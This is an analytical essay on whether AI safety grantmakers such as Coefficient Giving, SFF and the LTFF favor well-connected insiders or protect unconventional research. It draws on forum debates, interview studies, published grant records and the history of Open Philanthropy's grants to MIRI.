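Many of the critics belong to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and whose donors fund much alignment research. In 2023 one member started a thread on the movement's main forum to collect criticisms of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. The poster listed technical alignment organizations that had received substantial funding in the previous two years. All of them were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the poster concluded that close connections with Open Philanthropy's staff were almost a requirement for funding.

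A commenter pointed out that the list was only a selection and posted the public figures for large technical grants in 2021 and 2022, in which the Alignment Research Center, a well-known Berkeley group, had received just $265,000. Another commenter, who had spent time in Berkeley, thought the causation ran partly the other way. They said that people who care about AI safety move there because everyone else has, that those who have been there longest run organizations or make grants, and that they all go to the same parties. If that is right, a funder who chose groups only on merit would still fund many friends.

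*Issues with centralised grantmaking* makes a narrower and better complaint. People who have spent a lot of time in the movement's hubs are more likely to know someone who can vouch for them. The post accepts that busy funders need shortcuts like vouching, but objects to all of them using the same ones. It compares such funders to two antivirus programs that detect the same 90% of viruses, so the second adds very little.

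The best-known journalistic account is a December 2025 article in Transformer. It describes the official way to join the Alignment Forum, which is to post a lot of good alignment writing on LessWrong. That route judges people by their reasoning, but only by what they have posted on one site. The article also reports that a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism funds training programs such as MATS and ARENA. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. METR has also hired from Coefficient Giving.

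That last tie is probably less serious than it looks. Oliver Habryka, a critic of Open Philanthropy who runs the organization behind LessWrong, says both groups have mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest.

Transformer claims that a few ideas come to dominate, and its example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a model's internal computations in detail. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leadership and "associated grantmakers". Two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, had noted a similar influence in 2024, writing that students need advisers and "Funders need grant recipients." So money may have drawn academics toward the funders' agenda. But not all funders share that agenda, since the anonymous grantmaker described earlier mostly refuses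 to fund interpretability.

Readers who replied to Transformer's article disagreed about how current its critique was. One called most of it "a few years out of date", saying that organizations that once recruited among effective altruists now look elsewhere and that BlueDot Impact, which runs courses, advertises on LinkedIn. Another mentioned the UK AI Security Institute's efforts to attract academics. A third, who runs an AI safety program, agreed with the article and said the field puts too much weight on fast progress within its existing paradigm. The first two replies concern recruitment, and people recruited through LinkedIn may still be unknown to grantmakers.

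### What researchers told interviewers

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied the field from outside. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examines how the field's community forms and sustains itself through web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that she and four Princeton colleagues started in 2022 by looking at grants from the FTX Future Fund, the short-lived philanthropy of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. They also interviewed people who work on alignment, for a companion study of what that work involves.

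Ahmed and colleagues conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", whose recruiting and research reinforce each other. Navaie interprets their study as finding heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk of monoculture. This supports the critics' description of the setting but doesn't establish entrenchment, because the study started from grants the fund had made, which leave out everyone it refused.

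In the podcast discussion *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed also said that some FTX grants let computer science professors skip a semester of teaching, and that they thought of the money as "just a grant that I got from somewhere". At least some of those professors were probably outsiders, which doesn't fit very well with the idea that funding stays within a closed circle.

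Jenna Burrell, an editor of the journal issue that carried the study, told Hendrix that she had asked around for papers about power in AI that hadn't found a publisher, and that the contributors then helped review each other's work. Her co-editor Jacob Metcalf said earlier reviewers had often found such papers too negative about the AI community. So sympathetic editors used their contacts to publish work that other reviewers had resisted. Defenders of reputation-based funding say it protects unconventional work in much the same way, but someone outside Burrell's circle could also complain that the process favored insiders.

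For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes the field had made. Eight said it was too insular, four that people in it didn't think independently enough, and three that it was too close to the big AI companies. McLean chose people for variety, seniority and ease of contact, and warns that the counts show only how many people raised each point. Several respondents criticized the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early and influential alignment group, but nobody from MIRI was available for an interview.

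Some of the eight wanted better relations with AI ethics researchers or more contact with academia, and others disliked the jargon or the neglect of social science. McLean doesn't report any of them complaining about grants. A community can be insular in these ways and still have funders who judge strangers fairly, although that seems unlikely if the funders spend their time in it.

The interviews also support the defenders' case. Nine respondents thought the field had relied too much on theoretical arguments, and four said the same of its research. Adrià Garriga-Alonso doubted that infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under deep uncertainty, or the work of the independent researcher John Wentworth would help. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's older theoretical work, saying that there had been no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on. A panel with several people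 who shared Garriga-Alonso's views would probably give theorists low scores. Some theoretical agendas may therefore need protection from other alignment researchers as well as from academic machine learning.

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 to learn why so few of them study AI's effects by collecting data from people. Respondents rated each obstacle from 0 to 4. Lack of time came first at 2.6 and lack of funding second at 2.3, with no significant difference between technical researchers and the rest. This is only weak evidence that the main donors' networks don't leave social scientists with much less funding, because the sample is small and the question covered money from any source for one type of research.

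The interviews are more mixed. One governance researcher said that at a conference meant to bring the two sides together, "the safety groups have money and presence". Another participant, who helps review grants, saw funders becoming more open to social research. A technical researcher suspected that the safety community is prejudiced against traditional academia because it thinks much of the good work was done elsewhere. If funders agree, a professorship may do little to help an applicant they don't know.

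University advisers can also act as gatekeepers. A doctoral student told Bo and colleagues about an adviser who cared only about benchmarks and building more capable AI. The student planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" and make the result look like an ordinary AI thesis. Bo and colleagues mainly recruited conference attendees who had a publication or a senior post, so they mostly heard from people who had found some way to stay in the field.

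### The grantmakers' defense

Grantmakers are fairly open about judging the person. *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* says that when a fund rejects a project within its scope, the usual cause is "personal factors or person-project fit reasons". This is the most direct testimony that the plan itself often doesn't decide the outcome. That doesn't necessarily mean connections do, because a stranger can also demonstrate some personal qualities on paper, such as a record of finishing things.

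According to the same post, all grantmakers are extremely busy, and the best grants are far better than the marginal ones, even when judged in advance. A grantmaker who believes both has a good reason to use reputation and go first to people whose ability they have already seen. Alex Altair made much the same point to Transformer about vetting strangers.

Saving time is a different mechanism from the noisy estimates in the earlier model. Suppose an evaluator needs one hour to assess an acquaintance and five to assess a stranger as accurately. In twenty hours, the evaluator can assess twenty acquaintances or four strangers. An evaluator who wants to find as many good grants as possible will leave most strangers' applications unread, even though reading them properly would remove the strangers' disadvantage. A funder could fix this by hiring more people, but Coefficient Giving complained in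 a May 2026 recruiting post that the field lacks grantmakers.

The second defense is that a small field is bound to be closely connected. Transformer largely agrees, saying that "a tight social network isn't surprising" among people who worked almost alone for close to a decade. But the field is no longer so small. The same article reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. *EA is too reliant on personal connections* warns that organizations which assume everyone shares their values get into trouble when someone joins who doesn't. Its author admits that a related claim, about how close the movement's leaders are to ordinary members, is "based entirely on vibe". Still, trusting friends of friends will miss many people in a field of several thousand, even though it worked when there were only a hundred.

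Defenders also doubt that regranting, the usual remedy, would change much. The critic who opened the thread on Open Philanthropy wanted more of it, so that no single office could block a researcher whom respected colleagues admired. The commenter who knew Berkeley agreed that regrantors in other cities, or with other friends, might help, but expected that by default they would be the same people who were already receiving grants. In that case, regranting would help unconventional insiders, who would need only one admirer with a budget, but would do little for outsiders.

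### Two views of one SFF round

In April 2026 Terri Clark, who runs a small company in rural Michigan, applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) for money to build a local AI server with safeguards, including a way for people to shut the AI down. Clark had no contacts among effective altruists and had learned of SFF from a newsletter. Clark's *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some* describes the obstacles. SFF requires for-profit applicants to have a company and a company bank account, so Clark registered a company in order to apply. An online bank refused it an account, probably because the company was only days old. Clark also filled in the long form for charities before finding out that businesses use a different one.

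These problems have little to do with reputation, because project review also requires forms, often longer ones. Someone used to applying to the US National Institutes of Health, where an application can exceed 100 pages, has called SFF's application a lot easier. Clark's disadvantage was having nobody to ask, while insiders can find out from a friend which form to use.

Liron Shapira, one of the round's evaluators, did help. Shapira had publicly offered to check whether applicants' descriptions were clear, and told Clark that the first draft was too abstract. SFF lets applicants edit after submitting, so Clark rewrote it before the deadline. With one email, Clark had gone from being a stranger to being slightly known to one evaluator. Clark wrote the essay before SFF had decided anything, so it can't show how an unconnected applicant fares.

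Clark thinks the real filter is who knows to apply, given that SFF reports approving over 95% of applicants at its preliminary stage. The people this would affect most are missing from this testimony, because people who have never heard of SFF don't write about it, and neither do most people who gave up at the bank.

A few months later, one of the evaluators in that year's round, identified in the replies only as Zach, published *SFF is very suboptimal*. The work took much longer than the 30 hours SFF had told evaluators to expect. They were to spend one hour looking at the top of each of 150 to 200 applications and scoring their interest in it, which allows 18 to 24 seconds per application. Zach believes he read none in full, and says evaluators often relied on AI summaries. Most had never done the job, and they lacked information that professional grantmakers have.

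The post contains no claim that evaluators favored people they knew, but it is hard to see how anyone could sort applications at that speed without giving some weight to familiar names. Even an applicant who sends SFF a very long plan may therefore depend partly on reputation to get it read.

Two other features might work against entrenchment. Nobody at SFF is responsible for following applicants from year to year, so a past grant may count for less than it would with permanent staff. The S-Process also lets a single evaluator protect a project, but only if evaluators enter their preferences correctly. Until Zach objected, one evaluator's figures implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million.

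Ethan, who runs the organization that operates SFF, replied with several corrections:

| Zach's claim | Ethan's reply |
|---|---|
| AI generated the applications' short and often confusing names | Staff chose the names by hand |
| Evaluators had poor ways of dividing up the work | They did divide it, using the software to claim proposals |
| Applicants must submit a second application explaining why they need money quickly | It is part of the same form, and the question about urgency is optional |
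| A bug at first made it impossible to finish the screening | It affected three proposals, and staff fixed it within a day |
| SFF apparently doesn't interview its users | It does, though it would like to do more |

These corrections make SFF look better run than the post suggests, but they don't refute its main points about evaluators. Ethan confirmed that evaluators had to skim about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025, and form opinions on 50. He defended the long application, arguing that a shorter one would attract more low-effort submissions that compete for evaluators' attention. That is a real problem, but a long form also deters strangers who have no idea of their chances. Another evaluator from the same round endorsed the whole post but suggested that the $1.7 million figure made more sense in context.

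Zach's post criticized SFF, but he thought it did far more good than harm and guessed that its grants achieved over half of what a better system could with the same money. One commenter still objected that the post would damage SFF's reputation and suggested a private note. Another couldn't recall a foundation's grantmaker ever publishing such criticism, and gave SFF credit for that.

### Does criticizing funders cost applicants money?

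Evaluators risk less by criticizing a fund than people who need its money do. If applicants believe that criticism will count against them, reputation-based funding could narrow the field even if no funder punished anyone.

Most discussions of this go back to Cremer and Kemp (2021), who argued in *Democratising Risk* that existing ways of studying existential risk were not fit for purpose and might even increase harm. When they released the paper, they reported losing friends, collaborators and mentors over it. They said senior scholars had told them privately that criticizing central figures in effective altruism would cost them funding from donors such as Open Philanthropy, though they didn't know whether this fear was justified. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, replied publicly that he would be excited to fund in-depth criticism of its ideas.

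So there is good evidence that some senior researchers were afraid, but no evidence that a funder retaliated in this episode. Even so, *EA is very open to some kinds of critique* reports that several senior figures tried to stop the paper's publication, mostly because they thought it would offend funders, and that the affair caused conflict at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk for much of 2021.

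That post followed *Doing EA Better*, a long critique written anonymously by about ten effective altruists in early 2023, after FTX collapsed. The group also reported seeing grantmakers dismiss scientific work in public because the people doing it were "insufficiently value-aligned". This is more serious than the fears of senior scholars because it concerns what grantmakers themselves said. It would mean that applicants lose standing for their opinions, the penalty that most weakens the argument that funding on reputation protects unconventional work. But the group named no grantmaker or grant, so nobody can check the claim.

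In the forum discussion, one skeptic found the movement unusually open to criticism and asked which other critics had suffered serious consequences. The anonymous group answered that there are few examples because fear keeps critiques from appearing. That may be true, but examples would also be scarce if critics had little to fear.

Habryka has made the broadest accusation against Open Philanthropy. In a comment he labeled as speculation, he wrote that its grantees had to avoid being a public-relations risk or annoying its allies, and that people who didn't pick up on this would gradually lose their funding. He listed well-known founders of the field who he thought could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money for the work they considered most important. Another commenter, who was more tolerant of diplomacy, agreed that there was pressure to "stay in line". But Habryka's own organization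 had lost access to Open Philanthropy's funding, and he conceded in later edits that some of his examples were weaker than they looked. Open Philanthropy had funded nearly everyone on his list, directly or indirectly, as recently as 2022.

If Habryka is even partly right, the view that insiders look after each other needs revising. Nearly everyone on his list was an insider by any definition, but that didn't protect them once the largest funder began to worry about its public image. His account would challenge both critics who think connections are enough to get funding and defenders who think a strong reputation protects unusual work.

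There is even less evidence about criticism of AI companies. Habryka thought grantees could criticize OpenAI freely after its board briefly fired Sam Altman in 2023, but that harsh criticism of Anthropic was slightly risky. Open Philanthropy had a plausible motive to discourage it, because its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic and some of its staff had friends there. However, Transformer criticized both the AI companies and its main funder's social circle, though a news outlet may have more freedom to do this than a researcher whose grant is up for renewal.

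A fair test would compare the later funding of researchers who publicly criticized a funder or a company with that of similar researchers who didn't. An anonymous survey could also ask grantees what they have decided not to publish, though it would miss anyone who had already left the field.

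## What the grant records show

A grant list shows who got money, how much and how often, but not what a grantee chose not to publish. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) both published fairly detailed records, but both funds are small. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit known for its work on AI control, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. That grant is larger than SFF's whole 2025 round, and larger than all the LTFF's grants since 2017 combined. SFF's 2025 round is about 3.5% of the roughly $1 billion that one Coefficient Giving staff member expected the organization to spend on AI in 2026. The detailed records therefore describe a small part of the money, and the largest funder may behave differently.

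### How many applicants get a grant

The LTFF published acceptance rates for two periods. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers the sixteen months from January 2022, and *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) covers the next eleven. In a desk rejection, managers reject an application without fully evaluating it.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
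|---|---|---|
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Money paid | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Average grant | $37,000 | $38,000 |
| Acceptance rate, all applications | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Acceptance rate without desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |

The acceptance rate roughly halved, probably because money ran short. Zhang and colleagues say the fund raised its bar at the end of 2022 and several more times in 2023, with a peak around September. In the simple model of an evaluator with no favorites, insiders' advantage grows as a funder becomes more selective. Insiders' share of LTFF grants should therefore have risen during 2023, even if the managers' attitudes didn't change. Only the fund's managers could check this, using their own files, because the reports leave out the rejected applicants and don't record which applicants the managers already knew.

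According to *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, the fund had grown from 34 grants in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023. Its few, mostly part-time managers probably didn't know that many grantees personally, though they may have known people who did.

The acceptance rate of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is harder to work out. SFF says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant, the small first grant that guarantees entry to a round. That figure leaves out applications that never reached the evaluators, so it can't be used to work out how many applicants fail at the preliminary stage. Terri Clark, the Michigan applicant, misread it as meaning that nearly everyone passes that stage.

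Most proposals that reach SFF's evaluators seem to get funded. SFF's 2025 list has 88 entries, and the head of the organization that operates SFF said that evaluators had about 120 proposals that year. If both numbers describe the same pool, nearly three in four received something. Many applications are therefore probably decided earlier, when one of SFF's "speculators" looks at the form. Speculators can stay anonymous, and SFF gives unsuccessful applicants no feedback. This earlier stage is the first place to check for favoritism toward insiders.

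Evaluators can bypass the speculators by adding an application to the round directly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) shows no Speculation Grant for nine of its 80 entries. Eight of the nine got money from the Fairness Track, a panel of three evaluators who look for ways AI could help disempowered people. Four of those eight were labs or professors at Brown, Berkeley, Rhode Island and Vanderbilt. The most likely explanation is that the Fairness evaluators brought in academics the speculators had passed over or never seen.

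University groups got about 6.5% of SFF's money in 2024, and over 90% of that came from the Fairness Track. In 2025 the track directed $1.8 million, less than SFF had planned, and the universities' share of the round fell to 1.7%. Both shares exclude university projects whose money goes through a separate charity. So for academics, access to SFF seems to depend heavily on who is on the panel and how much money they control.

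Location is harder to measure. SFF names the charity that receives each grant, but that charity often handles the money for a project based elsewhere. Testing the complaint that funders favor the Bay Area would require looking up where each team works.

### Repeat grantees and concentration

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributed $2 million in its late 2019 round, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. It expected to distribute $34.9 million in its 2025 round. About 86% of the 2025 money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, but a good deal of that paid for policy work rather than alignment research. The two largest grants went to the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, and the AI Policy Institute. SFF's totals are therefore only a rough guide to how it treats alignment researchers.

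No organization dominates. The largest grant in 2025 was 6% of the total, and the ten largest made up 38%, down from 41% in 2024. The median grant was about $240,000.

Past grantees did do well. Counting renamed organizations and separate teams within one organization, 36 of the 88 entries in 2025 belong to groups that also appear on the 2024 list. They got 62% of the money:

| SFF 2025 | Also on the 2024 list | Not on the 2024 list |
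|---|---|---|
| Entries | 36 | 52 |
| Share of money | 62% | 38% |
| Median grant | $458,000 | $170,000 |

Entrenchment would produce this pattern, but so would good judgment, because groups that have survived a year tend to be larger and can use more money. Some of the 52, such as the RAND Corporation, also aren't newcomers in the ordinary sense.

Other figures fit entrenchment less well. Of the 80 entries on the 2024 list, 45 don't reappear in 2025, though some of those groups may not have applied. Grant sizes also changed a lot from year to year. The AI Policy Institute's grant rose from $142,000 to $1.6 million, while the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's fell from $1.08 million to $565,000. If past grants steadily attracted larger ones, amounts should be more stable. SFF changes its evaluators every round, which probably weakens any advantage from past grants. It had scheduled its 2026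 main results for September, and repeating these counts on that list would show whether the pattern survives another change of evaluators.

In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), staff at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also simulated how the fund would have distributed an extra $5 million or $15 million. Only four recipients of the extra $15 million seem to be new to the round, including the regranting platform Manifund, and they would have received about a tenth of it. Nearly all the rest would have gone toward increasing existing grants.

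SFF left small recommendations out of that estimate, so the estimate may miss some newcomers. Still, the result complicates the model's earlier prediction that a richer funder will lower its bar and let in more outsiders. SFF can instead give the extra money to groups it has already chosen.

Some of the money also goes to other grantmakers. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) mentions an application to SFF for $1–1.5 million, and its *July 2021* (2021) records that the fund had by then received $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn through SFF. In 2024 SFF recommended another $1.1 million for three grantmakers: the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, Longview Philanthropy and Manifund. When the Long-Term Future Fund ran short of money in 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave it two dollars for each dollar from other donors. These funds have their own evaluators, so an applicant rejected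 by one can still get money from another. But anyone adding up grants across funders would count some of the money twice and overestimate the number of independent donors.

### How much one admirer can do

SFF's records are unusual in giving some indication of what a different decision rule might fund. Alongside the twelve human evaluators, SFF runs a simulated one, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, whose preferences are the average of theirs. In 2025 the simulated evaluator directed $3.6 million, about a tenth of the round.

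The simulated evaluator gave nothing to 57 of the 88 entries. It put 42% of its money into three fairly established organizations: FAR.AI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) got $1.6 million from the human evaluators and nothing from the simulated one. A champion rule seems at first to have protected many projects that would have gone unfunded under averaging.

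That overstates it. SFF evaluators say how much each additional dollar to an applicant is worth, so the simulated evaluator has less reason to support a group that others have already funded. It also has only a tenth of the money, which runs out before the evaluator reaches projects it rates moderately well. SFF could get a better answer by rerunning the round with the simulated evaluator allocating the whole budget.

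In SFF's 2025 round, 33 of the 88 entries got money from only one of the three panels. The Freedom Track, whose three evaluators look for ways to prevent concentrations of power, directed $14 million, or 41% of the round, up from 17% the year before. SFF had planned on $2–4 million. The larger amount was partly Tallinn's choice, since he decides how far to defer to each evaluator. It meant that an applicant those three people liked could do very well whatever the other nine evaluators thought.

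Evaluators can also publicly disown a grant. At least one did so in 2025 for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, and Zig Zag Technology. None of the theoretical alignment groups drew an objection. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had doubted that John Wentworth's work or infra-Bayesianism would help, but Wentworth received $258,000 and CORAL, a group that works on infra-Bayesianism, received $140,000. Each received money from two panels and from the simulated evaluator, so SFF's evaluators seem to have liked both agendas enough that neither depended on a single supporter. SFF may be protecting this work from academics or other alignment researchers who think it is misguided, but it is hardly going against the views of its own circle.

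The LTFF had a milder champion rule. Zhang and colleagues say its managers leaned toward funding a project when one of them was very excited and the others were more neutral. They give the example of a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for people entering the field. The manager in charge strongly supported the grant, but two others who studied it in detail doubted that it met the bar for funding. Oliver Habryka wasn't particularly enthusiastic about any single project the grant covered, but had heard of many people benefiting from the group's help. The managers voted to approve it. Habryka's reason was reputational, and reasonable because this kind of help leaves little evidence that a stranger could examine, but a new group offering the same websites would have had no such reports in its favor.

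### Evaluators who run organizations

Several evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lead organizations that could apply for its grants. SFF named nine of its twelve evaluators for 2025, and four organizations that they lead or founded are easy to identify. SFF funded two of them in 2025, MIRI and EthicsNet. The other two, the AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme at Cambridge and the Balsa Policy Institute, aren't on the 2025 grant list, though SFF funded both in 2024.

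| Evaluator and panel | Organization | Year | From the evaluator's own panel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, Main | MIRI | 2025 | $46,000 | $1,607,000 |
| Nell Watson, Freedom | EthicsNet | 2025 | $79,000 | $80,000 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, Freedom | Balsa Policy Institute | 2024 | $33,000 | $33,000 |
| Nell Watson, Freedom | EURAIO | 2024 | $38,000 | $38,000 |

MIRI's grant is by far the largest of these. It rose from $54,000 in 2024 to $1.6 million in 2025, and Bourgon and Soares were both named evaluators in the second year but not the first. But 97% of the money came from the Freedom Track, on which neither served. Most of the grant was also a matching pledge, which MIRI could collect only by raising the same amount from other donors. MIRI was also the receiving charity for half of a separate $593,000 grant to the Eisenstat Research Program, to which the Main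 Track contributed $251,000.

The three smaller grants came almost entirely from the evaluator's own panel. SFF doesn't break the figures down by panelist, so the other two panelists may have supplied all of the panel's share. Whether they did depends on SFF's rules for conflicts of interest.

None of this shows that an evaluator voted for their own organization. Serving as an evaluator could still have brought an advantage, because evaluators adjust their preferences after discussing applicants with one another, and they spend months working with the people who are judging their organization. A fairer test would use all of SFF's rounds to compare organizations' results in years when their leaders were evaluators with results in years when they weren't, though anonymous evaluators would leave gaps in the data.

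### Whether the grants worked

The records so far concern who got money. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, tried to find out what the grantees did with it. The study covers the LTFF's rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, which gave grantees at least two years to produce something. Of 28 grants, Sempere left out five because of perceived conflicts of interest and graded the other 23, worth $803,650:

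| Result | Grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 18% |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

Sempere describes this as a success rate of 30 to 40%. The rate in the table looks a little higher, since 11 of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. If all six unknown cases were successes, the rate would be 74%. Sempere found the result "intuitively disappointing" but thought it might reflect the right amount of risk for a fund hoping for a few big successes.

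Sempere worked alone, mostly from brief searches of Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and warned that the evaluations were speculative. Following up with some grantees revealed work that the searches had missed. This method can favor insiders, because a grantee who posts on LessWrong will look more productive than one who writes elsewhere or not at all. The grades are also relative to expectations, so someone from whom the fund expected a lot could do better work than a newcomer and still get a worse grade. Even if the table separated insiders from outsiders, then, it wouldn't show whether the fund had held them to the same standard.

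Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for seemed to do significantly better. Sempere suggests a model in which people start unpaid, show they can do the work and get money later, but adds that this "has tradeoffs". One is that it excludes people who can't afford to work for free. The finding supports judging applicants by their record, which a funder can do without knowing them. That test would favor a stranger with years of relevant experience over a well-liked insider trying something new.

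The LTFF's later write-ups also mention outcomes, but Linchuan Zhang and colleagues warn that the grants they highlight are unrepresentative. Even these successes are open to dispute. The fund had supported Logan Smith and Hoagy Cunningham, who used sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding interpretable patterns inside a language model. Zhang, the report's main author, thought that such work, by independent researchers and by Anthropic, was among the most meaningful advances of 2023. A senior figure in the field who read a draft strongly disagreed, arguing that Anthropic's version was much more valuable because only it gave other researchers enough evidence to build on. Zhang found this plausible but didn't feel qualified to settle the disagreement. Grading a hundred obscure results will be difficult if experts can't agree on the value of a prominent one after publication.

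The Survival and Flourishing Fund's records are less useful here because the fund generally doesn't track what grantees do after a grant, according to its FAQ (2026).

### The dataset that would answer the question

Testing whether reputation-based funding favors insiders or protects unconventional work requires information that funders don't publish or, in some cases, don't collect. Public records leave out rejected applicants and whether an evaluator knew the applicant. The lists of successful applicants are also incomplete. Of the LTFF's 141 grantees in 2023–24, 25 asked for anonymity in the public reports and another 13 asked the fund not to publish a report on their grant.

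A useful dataset would have one row for every application, including desk rejections, with:

- each evaluator's connection to the applicant, noted before reading the plan: a personal acquaintance, a reader of their work, someone who had heard of them from others, or none of these;
- each evaluator's score before any discussion, and how far the final decision was from the cut-off;
- ratings of the written plan, without the applicant's name, by reviewers from a stated group such as academic machine learning;
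- a grade for the applicant's work about three years later, from judges who don't know who got the grant.

The ratings of written plans would test whether funding on reputation protects unconventional work, and the other columns would test whether it entrenches insiders. Judges would also have to grade the work of rejected applicants, some of whom will have left the field.

Testing whether insiders face a lower bar requires many marginal grantees, meaning those who were only just accepted. In the earlier model, a funder who moderately favored insiders accepted them at an expected quality of 0.75 but required 1 from outsiders. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, a study would need about 110 marginal grantees from each group if its judges measured quality perfectly. If the judges' errors had a standard deviation of 1, as large as the spread of quality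 among applicants, it would need about 360 from each. The LTFF paid 468 grants over the two periods in the table, and only some were marginal, so a study would probably have to combine several funders' records.

Lightcone Commons, the new S-Process platform, may make that easier. Caleb Parikh writes in *Closing the LTFF* that it has imported almost all LTFF applications whose applicants gave permission. Its evaluators rank projects by priority, and several funders, including Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, planned to take part in a first round of $15–25 million, the results of which have since been announced. Its operators should therefore have rankings for both funded and unfunded projects, and they plan another round roughly every three months. They could start recording whether evaluators know the applicants by adding one question to the evaluators' form.

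Privacy is a harder problem. Sempere kept all but two of the grant-by-grant evaluations private because a bad public grade could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed. Rejected applicants never agreed to public scrutiny and would have more reason to object. A funder could instead give an outside researcher confidential access to its records and let them publish only the totals.

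## Case histories of unconventional researchers who sought funding

Grant records show who got money but seldom why a funder backed someone whose ideas others thought misguided. Finding the reasons requires following individual decisions and asking whether project review would have refused the work, whether the applicant was already an insider, and whether reputation or the decision rule determined the outcome. Most of the evidence comes from the funders, so the reasons below are the ones they were willing to publish.

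### MIRI and the unfavorable review

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the closest thing to a direct test of whether reputation-based funding protects unconventional work. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, reviewed MIRI's research in 2016 and judged it unfavorably, but still gave MIRI money.

MIRI's main agenda at the time, "agent foundations", was to find the mathematical principles behind reliable reasoning. One problem was how a system should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it lacks the computing power to check. Few academics worked on such questions. But MIRI was already an insider when the review began, because Open Philanthropy's staff had been talking to it for years, and those conversations had helped persuade them to work on AI risk.

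MIRI chose five recent results for Open Philanthropy to examine. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each of the four written results, and Open Philanthropy also recruited eight academics as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, one of its program officers, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. With one clear exception, the reviewers thought the work was nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They also generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial to reducing the risk from AI, especially if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

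Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. It decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

Some of Open Philanthropy's reasons concerned the limits of the review. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic adviser. MIRI had also predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for. If that was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence about whether MIRI had made progress. But a group that had made no progress could make the same prediction, and Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative way to assess the work.

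Other reasons for funding MIRI had little to do with its research plan. MIRI had described the alignment problem in depth when hardly anyone else was doing so, and had helped other researchers get started. Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI's values were especially close to its own, particularly on effective altruism. Critics of reputation-based funding could fairly object to that last reason, since sharing a funder's values is weak evidence that someone can do good research. Reputation also counted against MIRI, because Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's undiplomatic style had put mainstream AI researchers off the subject.

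The grants then grew:

| Year | Grant | What settled the amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 for one year | Staff judgment after a mostly unfavorable review |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | Staff judgment after one very positive outside review |
| 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | The average of a committee's proposals |
| 2020 | $7.70 million over two years | The average of a committee's proposals |

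The 2017 grant was $1.25 million a year, not far below the amount Open Philanthropy had decided against in 2016. The main change was a glowing review of "logical induction", MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. According to Open Philanthropy, the reviewer was interested in AI safety and generally regarded as outstanding in machine learning. No outside academic had reviewed this result, which may have been MIRI's best work, in 2016, because MIRI hadn't yet written it up and had asked for confidentiality.

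The advisers still leaned toward skepticism, so the decision came close to a rule that one champion is enough. But the champion had to be well regarded, and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers also rated this reviewer as outstanding. MIRI's history and shared values still mattered too, as Open Philanthropy said it wouldn't generally give a lab so much because of one such review.

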